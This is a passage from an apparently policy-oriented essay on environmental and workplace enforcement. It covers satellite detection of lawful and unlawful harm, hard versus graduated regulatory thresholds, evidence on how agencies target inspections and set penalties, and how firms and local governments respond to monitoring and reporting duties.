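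The annual average also hides short peaks. A refinery could release a large amount of benzene over one two-week period and stay below the action level if its other readings were low. An average suits cancer risk, which depends mainly on long exposure, but is less suited to the immediate effects of a big release.

### Deforestation and missing permits

Satellites also detect forest clearing, where the main legal question is usually whether the landowner had permission. In most cases, Brazil's Forest Code lets owners of forested land in the Amazon clear up to 20% of a property if they first get authorization. Authorized and unauthorized clearings look the same in a satellite image, so analysts have to overlay the image on property boundaries, protected areas and official permit records to tell them apart.

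MapBiomas, a Brazilian network of nonprofits, universities and technology companies, does this routinely. In its reports for 2019 to 2021, it found signs of illegality in well over 90% of the deforestation it detected. Often the sign was only that no permit could be found in the public records, which were incomplete in some states. Even so, the proportion is far higher than the 17% in Wisconsin, because few landowners had the permit that would have made their clearing lawful.

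Yet MapBiomas reported in 2022 that federal agencies had acted on fewer than 3% of alerts since the start of 2019. Narrow law cannot explain much of this, because the agencies had authority over most of the clearings. They rarely used it because they lacked staff, chose other priorities or worked under a government with little interest in enforcement. A high share of violations therefore doesn't guarantee a high response rate, and a legal duty can produce a response even where there is no violation, as the refineries show.

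### A hard threshold and a graduated rule

A rule with a hard threshold imposes full duties on everyone above a line and none on anyone below it. A graduated rule increases the duties in steps. The invented example below applies both rules to ten sites whose size and annual harm are known. The hard rule covers sites of size 1,000 or more. The graduated rule imposes the same full duties on those sites, imposes lighter duties on sites of size 300 to 999, and exempts the rest.

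| Site | Size | Units of harm | Hard rule | Graduated rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 20 | Full duties | Full duties |
| B | 1,200 | 14 | Full duties | Full duties |
| C | 950 | 16 | None | Lighter duties |
| D | 900 | 12 | None | Lighter duties |
| E | 700 | 10 | None | Lighter duties |
| F | 600 | 9 | None | Lighter duties |
| G | 400 | 8 | None | Lighter duties |
| H | 300 | 6 | None | Lighter duties |
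| I | 150 | 3 | None | None |
| J | 100 | 2 | None | None |
| **Harm covered** | | **100** | **34%** | **95%** |

Site C does more harm than site B, but the hard rule does not cover it because it is slightly smaller. A monitoring tool that found all ten sites would have a violation share of at most 20% under the hard rule, even if both large sites were breaking it.

The difference between 34% and 95% makes the graduated rule look better than it is, because a rule can cover a harm without preventing it. Suppose full duties prevent 80% of a site's harm and cost it $10,000, while lighter duties prevent 40% and cost $3,000. The hard rule then prevents 27 units of harm for $20,000, and the graduated rule prevents 52 units for $38,000, which is about the same cost per unit. Legislators could instead keep the hard rule and lower its threshold to 300. That would prevent 76 units for $80,000, or over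 40% more per unit, because six smaller sites would have to pay for full duties.

These results depend on how harm is spread across the sites. If A and B caused 90 of the 100 units of harm, the hard rule would already cover 90% of it and the lighter duties would add little. Legislators therefore need to know how much harm the small sites cause, which is hard to find out if only large sites have to report.

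Cuadros (2026), in *EPA to Loosen Methane Rules, Boosting Pollution From Oil and Gas Wells*, reports that low-producing "stripper wells" supply only 6% of US oil and gas but release roughly half of the sector's methane. Per unit of fuel, that is about 16 times as much as other wells release. Stripper wells tend to be old and poorly maintained. A threshold based on production would put many of them in the most lightly regulated group, although they most need attention.

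One of the two options in EPA's October proposal would sort wells in this way, with separate standards for "marginal" and other wells. The super-emitter program's cutoff was just as sharp, but it was based on the leak rate, so a tiny well releasing 100 kilograms an hour would have crossed it. What a rule measures can matter more than whether it has one step or several.

### The case for hard lines

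Predictability is probably the most important advantage of hard lines. A Wisconsin farmer with 600 cows can tell, without consulting a lawyer or a hydrologist, that the state's winter ban on spreading manure does not apply. If the rule instead prohibited any spreading likely to pollute a stream, the farmer would have to guess how the snow would melt and how an official would later judge that guess.

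Clear thresholds are also easy to apply. An official can count cows or look up a production figure, whereas proving that one field's manure harmed one lake takes expert evidence and may be impossible when dozens of farms drain into it. Clear thresholds limit favoritism too, since an official can't easily claim that a friend's 2,000-cow farm is below the threshold. Graduated rules keep some of these advantages, because each step is a clear threshold, but they give officials more thresholds to check and more operators to supervise.

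EPA emphasizes that the proposal would spare small operators. It counts over 990,000 oil and gas wells in the United States, of which about 783,000, or 79%, are marginal. Families own many of these wells and use the fuel to heat their homes or the income to pay for retirement. The agency argues that the 2024 standards would have forced many marginal wells to close. The fact sheet is advocacy for the proposal, but it is right that equipment and paperwork that cost the same at every site are a much larger burden on a well that earns very little.

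Imposing the same duties on small wells, which are 79% of the total, would also give inspectors almost five times as many sites to visit as covering only the larger ones. Still, a high cost per site is a better argument for lighter duties than for none. If Cuadros's figures are right, small wells emit too large a share of the methane to justify a complete exemption on environmental grounds. A legislator might still prefer one to protect the owners' incomes, but much detectable harm would then remain lawful.

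### Detecting harm or screening for violations

Designers can build a tool that detects harm and leave people to work out whether anyone broke the law, as the Wisconsin researchers did. Or they can include these legal conditions in the software, so that it looks for likely violations.

A prototype from the University of Amsterdam attempts the second. In *Automated Call for Action*, Jurkevicius and Hsu (2026) tested it on reports from two plants at the Tata Steel site in the Netherlands that turn coal into coke. The factory notified the Dutch environmental service of 707 unusual incidents there in 2025, more than inspectors could easily examine in depth, and the researchers screened the 74 from March. Because the prototype relies on the factory's own notifications, it sorts reports rather than monitoring the plants.

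For each incident, the software estimates where the wind carried the release and takes readings from the nearest air monitor in its path. It adds any complaints from residents there, then retrieves the eight of 42 permit conditions that seem most relevant. A large language model uses all this to write an incident report that cites the conditions. The model then combines the month's reports and recommends for or against a formal investigation, or calls the evidence inconclusive.

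When the software used a standard search method to find the relevant legal text, 58% of the reports cited a condition that applied only to the other plant. The researchers then labeled each condition by plant and moved those for the wrong plant to the bottom of the search results, which reduced the figure to zero. They caution that the software could still have chosen the wrong condition for the right plant.

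The measurement condition was a more basic problem, because the permits limit what leaves the chimney, while the public monitors measure outdoor air up to about four kilometers away. High outdoor readings can suggest that a plume reached residents, but they can't show that the plant exceeded a chimney limit. None of the monitors measures benzene or several other substances subject to enforcement at the plants. The model's usual recommendation was therefore "inconclusive", which seems right. Without the air readings, it recommended an investigation in two runs out of three. Three runs are too few to establish much, but a screening tool should not give more definite recommendations when it has less evidence.

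Legal screening can discard information about harm, as the treatment of complaints shows. Incidents that matched at least one complaint had a higher median air-quality severity score (0.59) than the others (0.26), although the difference was statistically significant at only one of the plants. Complaints therefore seem to contain some information about what residents were breathing. Yet removing complaints did not measurably change the quality scores that another language model gave the reports. Jurkevicius and Hsu attribute this to the permits, which do not regulate complaints, and want experts to decide how complaints should count.

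Legal screening is attractive mainly because it should send enforcers fewer useless alerts. The researchers have not yet shown that the prototype does this. It writes a report on every incident, and they could not check its recommendations against real decisions because they found no public record of which incidents inspectors had thought worth investigating. The benefit is still plausible, since a perfect legal screen would have spared Wisconsin's staff the alerts about lawful spreading, and the department might then have kept the tool.

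Deleting the alerts would have erased the record of that lawful spreading. Nobody could then have used those events to argue that the ban was too narrow, or gone back to them after a change in the law. Real software would also sometimes have mistaken a large farm's manure for a small neighbor's and deleted the alert, making the error harder to find and impossible to correct.

Designers can avoid some of this by having the software label events as probably lawful instead of discarding them. Storing these alerts costs little, but turning one into good evidence of harm is more expensive because someone has to visit the field or inspect the plant. An enforcement agency has little reason to spend staff time on events it can't act on. Unless an advocacy group, a researcher or another agency checks the alerts, the record of lawful harm will consist mostly of unconfirmed ones.

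## How agencies choose which violations to pursue

Agencies usually face more violations than they can pursue, even among the events they have authority over. In the eight years to 2020, 60% to 75% of the nearly 7,000 major facilities with US Clean Water Act permits reported not complying with federal law, according to *Innovations for environmental compliance*, a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. Federal inspections fell by 45%, from nearly 22,000 in 2007 to 12,000 in 2017.

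With so few inspections, a lot depends on where the inspectors go. Several teams of economists have tried to measure how much this matters, mostly by comparing an agency's own choices with random selection, a fixed rule or a computer's ranking.

### Three aims and three lists

Suppose an agency can inspect two of six sites this year. For each site, it has estimated the chance that an inspector would find a violation, the harm the site will cause if it isn't inspected, and the share of that harm an inspection would prevent. The numbers are invented.

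| Site | Chance of a violation | Units of harm without a visit | Share a visit prevents | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry cleaner | 90% | 4 | 50% | 2 |
| Garage | 80% | 10 | 30% | 3 |
| Dye works | 50% | 20 | 40% | 8 |
| Cement works | 40% | 30 | 10% | 3 |
| Tannery | 30% | 12 | 50% | 6 |
| Power station | 10% | 40 | 5% | 2 |

The best pair of sites depends entirely on what the agency wants.

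| Aim | Sites visited | Expected violations | Harm at those sites | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find violations | Dry cleaner, garage | 1.7 | 14 | 5 |
| Go where the harm is | Power station, cement works | 0.5 | 70 | 5 |
| Avert harm | Dye works, tannery | 0.8 | 32 | 14 |

The power station does more harm than any other site, but its permit allows most of that harm, so an inspector would find little to correct. The dry cleaner is almost certainly breaking a rule but does hardly any damage. An agency that reports its success as the number of violations it finds will look best if it inspects the dry cleaner and the garage, but it would prevent nearly three times as much harm by inspecting the dye works and the tannery.

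The lists differ partly because the share of harm that a visit prevents varies widely between sites. If a visit prevented 20% of the harm at every site, the agency would avert the most harm by visiting the power station and the cement works, and it would only need to know how much harm each site caused. The example also leaves out deterrence. A dry cleaner that learns it will never be inspected may cause more harm, so a real agency has some reason to visit low-priority sites occasionally.

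Real agencies have to guess the contents of a table like this from old readings, complaints and the type of business. Suppose that 20 of 100 sites are breaking a rule and the agency can inspect 20. If it chooses at random, it will find about four violations. A rough signal that flags 80% of the violators and 20% of the compliant sites would produce 32 flags, half of them correct, so inspecting 20 of the flagged sites would find about ten violations. A better tool that still flagged 80% of the violators but only 5% of the compliant sites would produce 20 flags, and inspecting those sites would find 16 violations. The improvement comes entirely from having fewer false alarms.

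### Extra inspections in Gujarat

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a field experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, that compared a regulator's inspection choices with random ones. The researchers worked with the state's Pollution Control Board to double the inspection rate at a random group of factories.

Indian law lets regulators close a badly polluting plant or cut off its utilities, but they have too few qualified inspectors to handle all the polluters, according to a project summary, also called *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, from J-PAL, a research center that specializes in randomized trials. In 2008, the year before the experiment began, inspectors visited the average plant in the sample about 1.2 times, and about four in ten plants got fewer visits than the rules required.

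The sample contained 960 plants, nearly half of them in textiles. Half the plants received extra inspections, which brought them up to the prescribed minimum. Each of these plants received one visit in the first quarter of the year and had a two-in-three chance of another in each later quarter. The Board could not direct these extra visits to plants it suspected.

The extra inspections achieved little. When the researchers took their own pollution readings at the end, about 61% of the readings were within the legal limit in plants with no extra inspections. The share was about four percentage points higher in plants with extra inspections, a difference only just distinguishable from chance. The *Supplement to “The Value of Regulatory Discretion”* reports no detectable change in the share of readings below two, five or ten times the limit. Any improvement therefore seems to have come from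 plants slightly over the limit, while about 7% of readings were at least five times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues suspect poor targeting, because the random visits turned up fewer extreme violators than the Board's own visits did. The Board's leniency after inspections may also have mattered, because it gave mildly polluting plants little to fear from an extra visit. At each step in a case, officials left the plant alone about 83% of the time, and roughly 70% of the time even when the latest reading was more than five times the limit. These officials did not know which inspections were part of the experiment, so they had no reason to treat the extra reports differently.

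When the Board chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it expected to be dirtiest. These could get ten visits a year, while half of the plants got less than one. To find out whether this was sensible, Duflo and colleagues modeled how plants decide whether to cut pollution, given the chance of an inspection and the penalties that could follow, and used the experiment to estimate parts of the model. In their simulations, inspections assigned by the Board reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

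The difference is large, but it is an estimate from the model, and the experiment never directly compared two equal sets of inspections. Random selection is also a weak benchmark, because an agency that knew only which plants were large and burned coal should do better than chance.

The researchers also concluded that the Board had poor information about pollution and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. They ran further simulations to show how better information would change which plants were inspected. The simulated regulator had 900 plants, a budget of about one and a half inspections per plant, and could observe 15%, 30% or 60% of the unexplained variation in pollution. At 15%, it did best by concentrating inspections on the few plants that looked dirtiest, whereas at 60% it did better by spreading them more widely.

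When a regulator's signal is weak, a slightly bad reading means almost nothing, so only a terrible one is worth acting on. A regulator with a good signal can trust moderately bad readings too, and acting on them can be worthwhile because some moderately dirty plants can clean up cheaply. A new monitoring tool could therefore bring inspectors to plants that had seemed too unremarkable to visit, and give them better evidence about the worst ones.

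### Workplace injuries in the United States

Gujarat's plants had emission limits, so harm and violations were closely linked. The link is looser in workplace safety. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) comes closer to measuring harm averted. It examined a US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) program that identified dangerous workplaces and assigned some of its inspections among them at random.

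Without the random assignment, it would be hard to tell what an inspection did. A workplace tends to improve after an unusually bad year whether or not anybody inspects it, so a simple before-and-after comparison would credit inspections with improvement that would have happened anyway. Random assignment let the researchers compare workplaces that differed mainly in whether OSHA had selected them.

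On average, an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction. So without an inspection, a typical workplace in the program would have had about 27 serious injuries in that time, or more than five a year.

The researchers then used machine learning to predict how many injuries each workplace would have and how many an inspection would prevent. They estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries as it did by inspecting the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most. Choosing the workplaces with the most predicted injuries could have prevented nearly as many.

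The small difference between those two strategies helps agencies, because injuries are much easier to predict than the effect of an inspection. An agency can predict injuries with little more than records of past ones, but estimating the effect of an inspection at each kind of workplace requires a randomized program or something close to it, which few agencies have. In the six-site example, inspecting the sites with the most harm did badly because inspectors could fix so little at the power station and the cement works. OSHA's most dangerous workplaces evidently had more problems that inspectors could fix.

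The doubling is an upper estimate, and OSHA has not tested it by reassigning inspectors. It also assumes that what the researchers learned from the random inspections holds for the other inspections, which they examine in an online appendix to *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*. The researchers still recommend that OSHA adopt machine learning, in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024).

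Injury rates can be a poor guide to which workplaces are violating safety rules. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*, a blog post by a University of Pennsylvania researcher, argues from OSHA's enforcement data that targeting by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many firms that have high injury rates but are fully compliant. This targeting also misses firms that underreport injuries and firms with serious hazards that have not yet badly hurt anyone. An OSHA manager who judged inspections by citations per visit might therefore abandon injury-based targeting, even if it was preventing more injuries than the alternative.

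Some research on targeting counts violations. SIEPR describes work by Miyuki Hino, Elinor Benami and Nina Brooks, who used machine learning on more than 300,000 facilities regulated under the Clean Water Act and estimated that inspectors could find twice as many violations without making more visits. That would be very useful to an enforcement office, but how much cleaner the water would get depends on whether the extra violations resemble those of the dye works or the dry cleaner.

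### Penalties for California's sewage plants

An agency still has discretion after it finds a violation, because it has to decide on a penalty. California's water regulation is a good place to study that decision in isolation, because about 95% of the recorded violations come from facilities' own reports and the regulator seldom has to search for them.

Nine regional water boards decide on the penalties, weighing factors such as the sensitivity of the water, the violator's record and its ability to pay. State law requires a penalty of at least $3,000 for every serious violation and for lesser ones that a facility keeps repeating. Kang and Silveira (2021), in *Understanding Disparities in Punishment*, studied 228 sewage treatment plants and found that the boards had penalized only about 68% of the violations from 2000 to 2010 to which the minimum applied, excluding those that state law exempts.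 The boards evidently had some discretion in practice even when a penalty was mandatory.

Penalties also varied a great deal for similar violations. Major facilities and those in richer counties were more likely to pay. To work out why, Kang and Silveira modeled a board that, in effect, announces a schedule of penalties for each plant. The plant knows its compliance costs, which the board can only estimate, and decides how careful to be. The board picks the schedule it thinks will minimize the total of compliance costs, environmental harm and the trouble of imposing penalties.

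The researchers estimated the model using California's introduction of a computer system for tracking violations and a statewide enforcement office in 2005 and 2006. Penalties became easier to impose, and the boards imposed more of them. Violations subject to the minimum penalty fell from an average of 1.39 per plant each quarter to 1.10. The researchers used the plants' response to tougher penalties to estimate what compliance cost the plants.

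With the model in hand, they could predict what would happen under different rules.

| Change | Average violations | Average penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Every plant faces the same penalty schedule | Down 6% | Up 1% |
| Each plant pays a flat rate per violation | Down 6% | Up 16% |
| Every board cares strongly about compliance and finds penalties easy to impose | Down 51% | Up 77% |

Kang and Silveira conclude in favor of discretion, although they find that violations would fall by 6% if every plant faced the same penalty schedule. Boards could achieve the same reduction with 2.5% less in penalties if they could still treat plants differently. More importantly, a uniform schedule would increase violations at major plants and at those the boards consider a high threat to water quality, while reducing them elsewhere. Discretion therefore does better when violations are weighted by the harm boards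 think they cause, rather than simply counted.

This relies on the boards being right about the harm. The model infers a board's views from its behavior by assuming that the board does what it thinks best. If a board goes easy on a plant because a member knows the manager, the model will attribute the leniency to a belief that violations there do little damage or cost a lot to punish. Because the model assumes that boards already do what they think best, restricting a board will necessarily look worse by the board's own standards, and the estimates show only how much worse.

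Kang and Silveira try to address this problem in the last row of the table. They imagined boards that treated every violation as seriously as any board treated its most serious ones, and that found it almost no burden to impose penalties. If the whole difference between these boards and the real ones came from corruption or laziness, these would account for 51% of violations. Kang and Silveira call the assumptions extreme and offer the figure as an upper bound, so the true share could be anywhere from zero to about half.

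Most of the spread in penalties came from differences in what compliance cost the plants. If every plant had faced a board with typical views, the spread would have shrunk by only about 11%, a change that was not statistically significant. Two plants can therefore pay very different amounts for the same violation without any favoritism, because it takes a bigger penalty to make a plant with high compliance costs take care.

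### Restaurant inspectors and an algorithm

The Gujarat and California studies compare officials' choices with chance or with a rigid rule. Increasingly, officials also have a computer's ranking that they are free to ignore. In *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms*, Kim, Glaeser and colleagues (2024) studied how restaurant inspectors in a large American city responded to such a ranking. Most of the detail below comes from an earlier draft with the same title by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues (2022).

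The city's 20 to 30 inspectors were supposed to visit each restaurant in their area twice a year but reached only about 40% of them. In February and March 2016, the city used three rankings of restaurants. Inspectors ranked those they intended to visit, a simple algorithm ranked restaurants by their average number of past violations, and a more sophisticated algorithm also used data from the review site Yelp, such as ratings and prices. The city mixed the top restaurants from all three lists in random order and asked inspectors to work down the combined list. It told them that data had helped to choose the additions but did not mention an algorithm.

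The city scored violations by seriousness, from one point for problems such as a building defect to five for a risk of food poisoning, such as poor refrigeration. Restaurants that only the inspectors had ranked in their top 20 averaged 6.8 points. Those that an algorithm had ranked in its top 20 averaged about five points more, the equivalent of one more serious violation. The two algorithms did about equally well, although there were too few inspections to rule out a sizable difference. The city could apparently have gotten most of the benefit from a spreadsheet of past averages.

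The inspectors mostly followed their own rankings. They visited 58% of the restaurants that only they had ranked highly, compared with 27% of those that only the sophisticated algorithm had ranked highly and 29% of those that only the simple algorithm had. Nearly all inspectors behaved this way.

Inspectors might have had good reasons to depart from the list, since they also have to limit their driving and catch up on overdue visits. When the city asked why they had departed from it, they gave many reasons, most often distance. But Glaeser and colleagues found that inspectors often passed over an algorithm's choice that was closer than the restaurant they visited next. The inspectors' choices had gone slightly longer without a visit (181 days, against 153 and 165 for the algorithms' choices), but the difference could easily be chance. The inspectors also did not find more of the most serious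 violations. They may have been following rules of thumb, since they seemed to favor older restaurants, chains and seafood places.

The study's main weakness is that nobody knows what the unvisited restaurants were like. Inspectors completed only 361 of 1,042 assigned visits. If they skipped the cleaner restaurants among the algorithms' picks, perhaps because they already knew them, the algorithms would look better than they were. The researchers found no sign of this in the rankings, but an inspector's knowledge of a particular kitchen wouldn't show up there.

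The algorithms also learned from past inspections, and some inspectors are stricter than others, so a restaurant's long record of violations may reflect a strict inspector rather than a dirty kitchen. This matters more if the goal is to prevent food poisoning, which the study did not measure, than if it is to predict citations.

Other cities seem to have had similar trouble. In one city that used algorithmic recommendations, 39% of the 36 inspectors never looked at them. The published version of *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* reports interviews with 55 departments, all of which left inspectors considerable authority over where to go.

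### The case for discretion

Discretion is usually defended on the grounds that inspectors have local knowledge, and some of the best evidence for this comes from Gujarat. The Board never saw the researchers' final pollution readings. Yet over the following year, among plants outside the extra-inspection group, those with readings above five times the limit got about 0.67 more inspections than plants within the limit, when the average was about 1.4. The difference remained after Duflo and colleagues controlled for each plant's size, industry and latest official readings. Inspectors evidently knew something that was not in their own data, perhaps from complaints or earlier visits.

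Managers at city and county inspection departments made the same argument to Glaeser and colleagues. One pointed out that restaurants near a baseball stadium need more attention as the season approaches, because they get busy and fall behind on hygiene. An algorithm that relies on past averages would miss this seasonal change. The example is sensible, but a city could also add the baseball schedule to its data. In the pilot, the inspectors' knowledge did not lead them to dirtier kitchens.

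Discretion also lets officials concentrate on the worst cases, which gave the Board its threefold advantage over random inspections. California's boards similarly charged higher penalties per violation to plants that committed many. Kang and Silveira estimate that a flat rate would require about 10% more in penalties to keep violations at the same level.

There is also a political argument for discretion, since legislators sometimes write rules that people accept only because officials seldom enforce them. In *Man vs. Machine*, Browne, Gazze and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned households in Fresno, California, to have the city's watering rules enforced by either inspectors or smart meters, which detect every violation. Automated enforcement raised the share of households punished from 0.1% to 14% and cut violations by 17%. It also increased customer complaints by 1,102%, and the city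 cancelled it. Inspectors had avoided this backlash by overlooking nearly all violations, though households used more water as a result.

### The case against discretion

Critics worry most about capture, in which an agency comes to serve the businesses it regulates. None of these studies found capture, but they can't rule it out. Kang and Silveira's upper bound of 51% is far too high to be reassuring. Capture seems unlikely in the restaurant pilot because the city moved inspectors to a new area every two years, and they rarely saw the same owner often enough to become friends.

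Other evidence of unequal treatment is firmer. Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel found that food-safety inspectors cite about 3.2% fewer violations with each further inspection in a day, according to The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants*. Inspectors also cite 5.1% fewer when an inspection might run past the end of their shift. A restaurant's hygiene score therefore depends slightly on when in the inspector's day the visit falls. Local knowledge can't justify that difference, and a manager could fix some of it by changing the schedule.

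California's water boards acted as though violations in richer counties did roughly 50% more harm than similar ones in poorer counties and were easier to punish. Kang and Silveira see this as evidence that the boards respond to what local people want, since richer people tend to be willing to pay more for clean water. Someone who swims downstream of a sewage plant in a poor county could reasonably call it unequal protection. The data fit both descriptions, and choosing between them depends on whether regulators should enforce more strictly where people would pay more for it.

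Some of the inequality reflects staffing. In 2006–2007, each enforcement employee at the Colorado River board was responsible for an average of 109 permits, compared with 539 in Los Angeles. A violator in Los Angeles could benefit from this heavier workload even if nobody decided to be lenient.

Finally, few people check these decisions. American courts seldom review a refusal to enforce, and managers may not check much more often. The restaurant inspectors ignored most of the algorithms' suggestions for two months, and the city learned how little they had gained by doing so only because researchers were comparing the results. In California, a third of the violations that were supposed to carry a mandatory penalty went unpunished.

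The case for discretion depends on the alternative. Officials who chose for themselves did much better than chance in Gujarat, and probably somewhat better than a uniform schedule in California. But the restaurant inspectors did worse than an average of past violations. An agency could use both findings by giving inspectors a ranked list and letting them depart from it if they write down why. A manager could then check their reasons against the results.

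### What the studies can say about lawful harm

In all of these studies, agencies chose among sites they had the power to inspect or punish. The Gujarat Board could close a plant, the water boards could fine one, and the restaurant inspectors could suspend a food permit. The researchers asked how well officials used these powers, so their results provide little direct evidence about what officials do when they find a harm they have no power over.

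The workplace study comes closest, because Johnson and colleagues counted injuries whether or not anybody had broken a rule. Inspections may have prevented some injuries by prompting managers to change lawful practices. But the 9% reduction is the effect of the whole inspection, including the threat of a citation, so it doesn't show what advice alone would have achieved. In Gujarat, the Board also sent some plants a letter reminding them of their pollution limits, which had no significant effect on pollution or compliance. That result is discouraging for gentle methods, although the letter concerned duties the plants already had.

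The targeting model gives a less direct reason for concern. When an agency can only compel compliance and no rule covers a harm, a visit prevents almost none of it. An agency trying to prevent as much harm as possible would then put the site at the bottom of its list, however much damage the site was doing, and better data would only make the agency more confident in that ranking. The same would be true of the lawfully spread manure in Wisconsin and any AI harm outside the laws that California's attorney general can enforce.

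## How companies respond to monitoring and to reporting duties

Companies and local governments change their behavior when they are monitored or must report problems. Some cause less harm. Others behave well only while someone is measuring, keep their operations just small enough to be exempt from a rule, or avoid looking for problems they would have to report.

### Cleaner air on monitoring days

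US counties have to keep particulate matter (fine dust and soot) below national limits, and EPA checks this with about 1,200 monitoring sites. Most sites use filters that staff must collect and take to a laboratory. EPA estimates that daily readings cost about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for a reading every sixth day. It lets many sites take readings every sixth day and publishes the dates in advance.

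Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around 1,193 sites that took readings every sixth day on monitoring days and on the days between. Particulate pollution was 1.6% lower on monitoring days, a difference about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. Weather can't easily explain this gap, because it doesn't follow a six-day calendar. There was no gap around sites that took readings every day, and when a sixth-day site closed, the gap around it disappeared.

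The gap was largest in counties at risk of exceeding the annual fine-particle limit of 15 micrograms per cubic meter. It exceeded 7% when the previous month's level was above that limit and was close to zero when the air had recently been clean. If ground readings fell by the same proportion, a county with 16 micrograms on ordinary days would record just under 15. But the official test averages three years of readings, so a few such months would change the result only slightly.

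Local governments probably contributed to the gap. The EPA penalizes counties rather than individual factories for missing the limits, and factories don't usually see last month's readings. Zou found that local agencies were 10% more likely on monitoring days to issue a public warning asking people to drive less and save energy. But this affected only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings, so it can't explain the whole gap. Companies may have contributed too. Large gaps were more common in places with many wood-product manufacturers, which often run below full capacity and so have room to adjust.

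The monitoring still did some good. After sites closed, pollution rose on former monitoring days and hardly changed on others, which suggests that polluters had been cutting back on monitoring days without making up for it later. More frequent readings would also help. Around sites that took readings every third day, the gap in pollution between monitoring days and other days was below 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

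Satellite monitoring also has gaps. A Wisconsin farmer who knew that the detection tool needed snow and a clear sky could wait for a cloudy week to spread manure.

### Staying just below a threshold

Wisconsin's winter ban gives farmers a reason to stop expanding at 999 animal units. Rothbacher and colleagues could not tell how many do, because the state requires permits only from larger farms and so has no good count of smaller ones. They point instead to hog farms in Iowa, but the research they cite, by two economists at the US Department of Agriculture, used census data on farms across the country.

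In 2003 the EPA tightened its manure rules for farms with more than a set number of animals, 2,500 in the case of full-grown pigs. Sneeringer and Key (2012), in *Stricter Rules Prompt Livestock Producers To Choose Farm Size*, compared the sizes of hog farms before and after the change. In 2002 the number of farms changed smoothly across the 2,500 line, but by 2007 farms had clustered just below it. An estimated 8% of the farms near the line that the rules might have covered had avoided them by staying below it, and in some states the figure was as high as 23%. The comparison with 2002 is important because a standard hog barn holds 1,200 animals, so a farm with two full barns would be just below the line even without the rules.

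The full study, *Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations* (2011), points out that a farm can avoid the rules without getting rid of pigs, by growing more slowly or opening at a smaller size. Farms that stayed below the size threshold gave up the lower cost per pig of a bigger farm, which suggests that they expected the rules to be expensive.

Chen, Lade and colleagues (2025), in *Size-based regulation and water quality*, studied how the 2003 rules affected rivers in Iowa. Downstream of large hog farms, ammonia fell by 6 to 8 percentage points, but phosphorus and dissolved oxygen improved little or not at all. Pollution increased downstream of the mid-sized farms that the rules exempted. Because there were also more of these farms, the researchers estimate that the rules had little discernible effect on water quality overall. Some of the mid-sized farms would have opened without the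 rules, so avoidance cannot fully explain this result.

A farm with 2,499 pigs is just under the federal size threshold. If its manure reaches a stream, the harm may be lawful, in which case a monitoring tool that finds it adds a confirmed detection but not a violation. A low share of violations among confirmed detections may therefore partly reflect how people have responded to the law, and that share could fall further as more of them learn where the threshold is.

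Companies can also exploit the wording of a reporting threshold. Wei and Heim (2026) describe one case in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a review of incident reporting in nine American industries. Some state laws exempted thefts of encrypted data from the duty to report a breach, since encrypted data is useless without the key. Companies then used this exemption to avoid reporting thefts in which the key was stolen too. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Companies presumably took more care once they could no longer hide the breaches, though the fall in complaints doesn't show what they did differently.

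### Switching off the monitor

A regulated party that runs its own monitor can take fewer readings. Local governments operate many of the air monitors that EPA uses to judge them, and Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether these monitors were more often off when local governments expected bad air. They began with a Jersey City monitor that officials were suspected of shutting down during the "Bridgegate" traffic jam of 2013. That monitor took 33% fewer samples on days with a pollution alert.

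Mu and colleagues then tested more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove intent in any particular case, because hot, stagnant weather might raise pollution and also break equipment.

It is harder to measure whether companies monitor less, because outsiders can't easily count the checks a company decided not to make. Wei and Heim cite research on firms that deliberately kept fewer records because they feared the documents would turn up in a lawsuit. Economists have worked out when a company benefits from this kind of ignorance.

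### When a company will report itself

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) that an agency can get a company that knows it has broken a rule to confess without weakening deterrence. The agency has to set the penalty for companies that confess slightly below the expected penalty for staying silent, which is the full fine multiplied by the chance of being caught.

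Suppose that 100 of 1,000 factories have an illegal spill each year. The fine is $100,000, and the agency inspects 20% of the factories at random, so a factory that keeps quiet about a spill pays $20,000 on average. If the agency charges $19,000 to anyone who reports a spill, all 100 factories will do better by reporting. They still pay nearly as much per spill on average, so they have almost as much reason to prevent one. The agency now learns about 100 spills instead of 20, early enough to clean them up. It also needs only 180 inspections instead of 200 to cover 20% of the factories that haven't reported a spill.

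The agency still has to carry out some inspections, because no company would report a spill and pay $19,000 if unreported spills were never fined. If a monitoring tool raised the chance of detection to 60%, the agency could charge up to $60,000 for a reported spill. Monitoring by the agency therefore complements reporting by companies.

A discount on the fine may not be enough to get companies to report if reporting has other costs. Suppose each spill also did $50,000 of damage to neighbors, who would sue if they knew the cause. A factory that stays quiet faces a 20% chance of paying $150,000 in fines and damages, or $30,000 on average. If it reports, it will owe the neighbors $50,000 even if the agency waives the whole fine, so it stays quiet.

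Lawful harm is an even harder case for this method. A lawful spill carries no fine, so an agency can't offer a reduced fine in exchange for a report. It has to rely on either voluntary cooperation or a separate legal duty to report, with a penalty for failing to report.

### When a company would rather not know

Large companies often don't know what their employees have done until they look. Jennifer Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, pointed out that monitoring employees both helps and hurts a company that is liable for every offense they commit. Monitoring deters some offenses, but it also produces evidence of the rest, which makes the authorities more likely to find out and punish the company.

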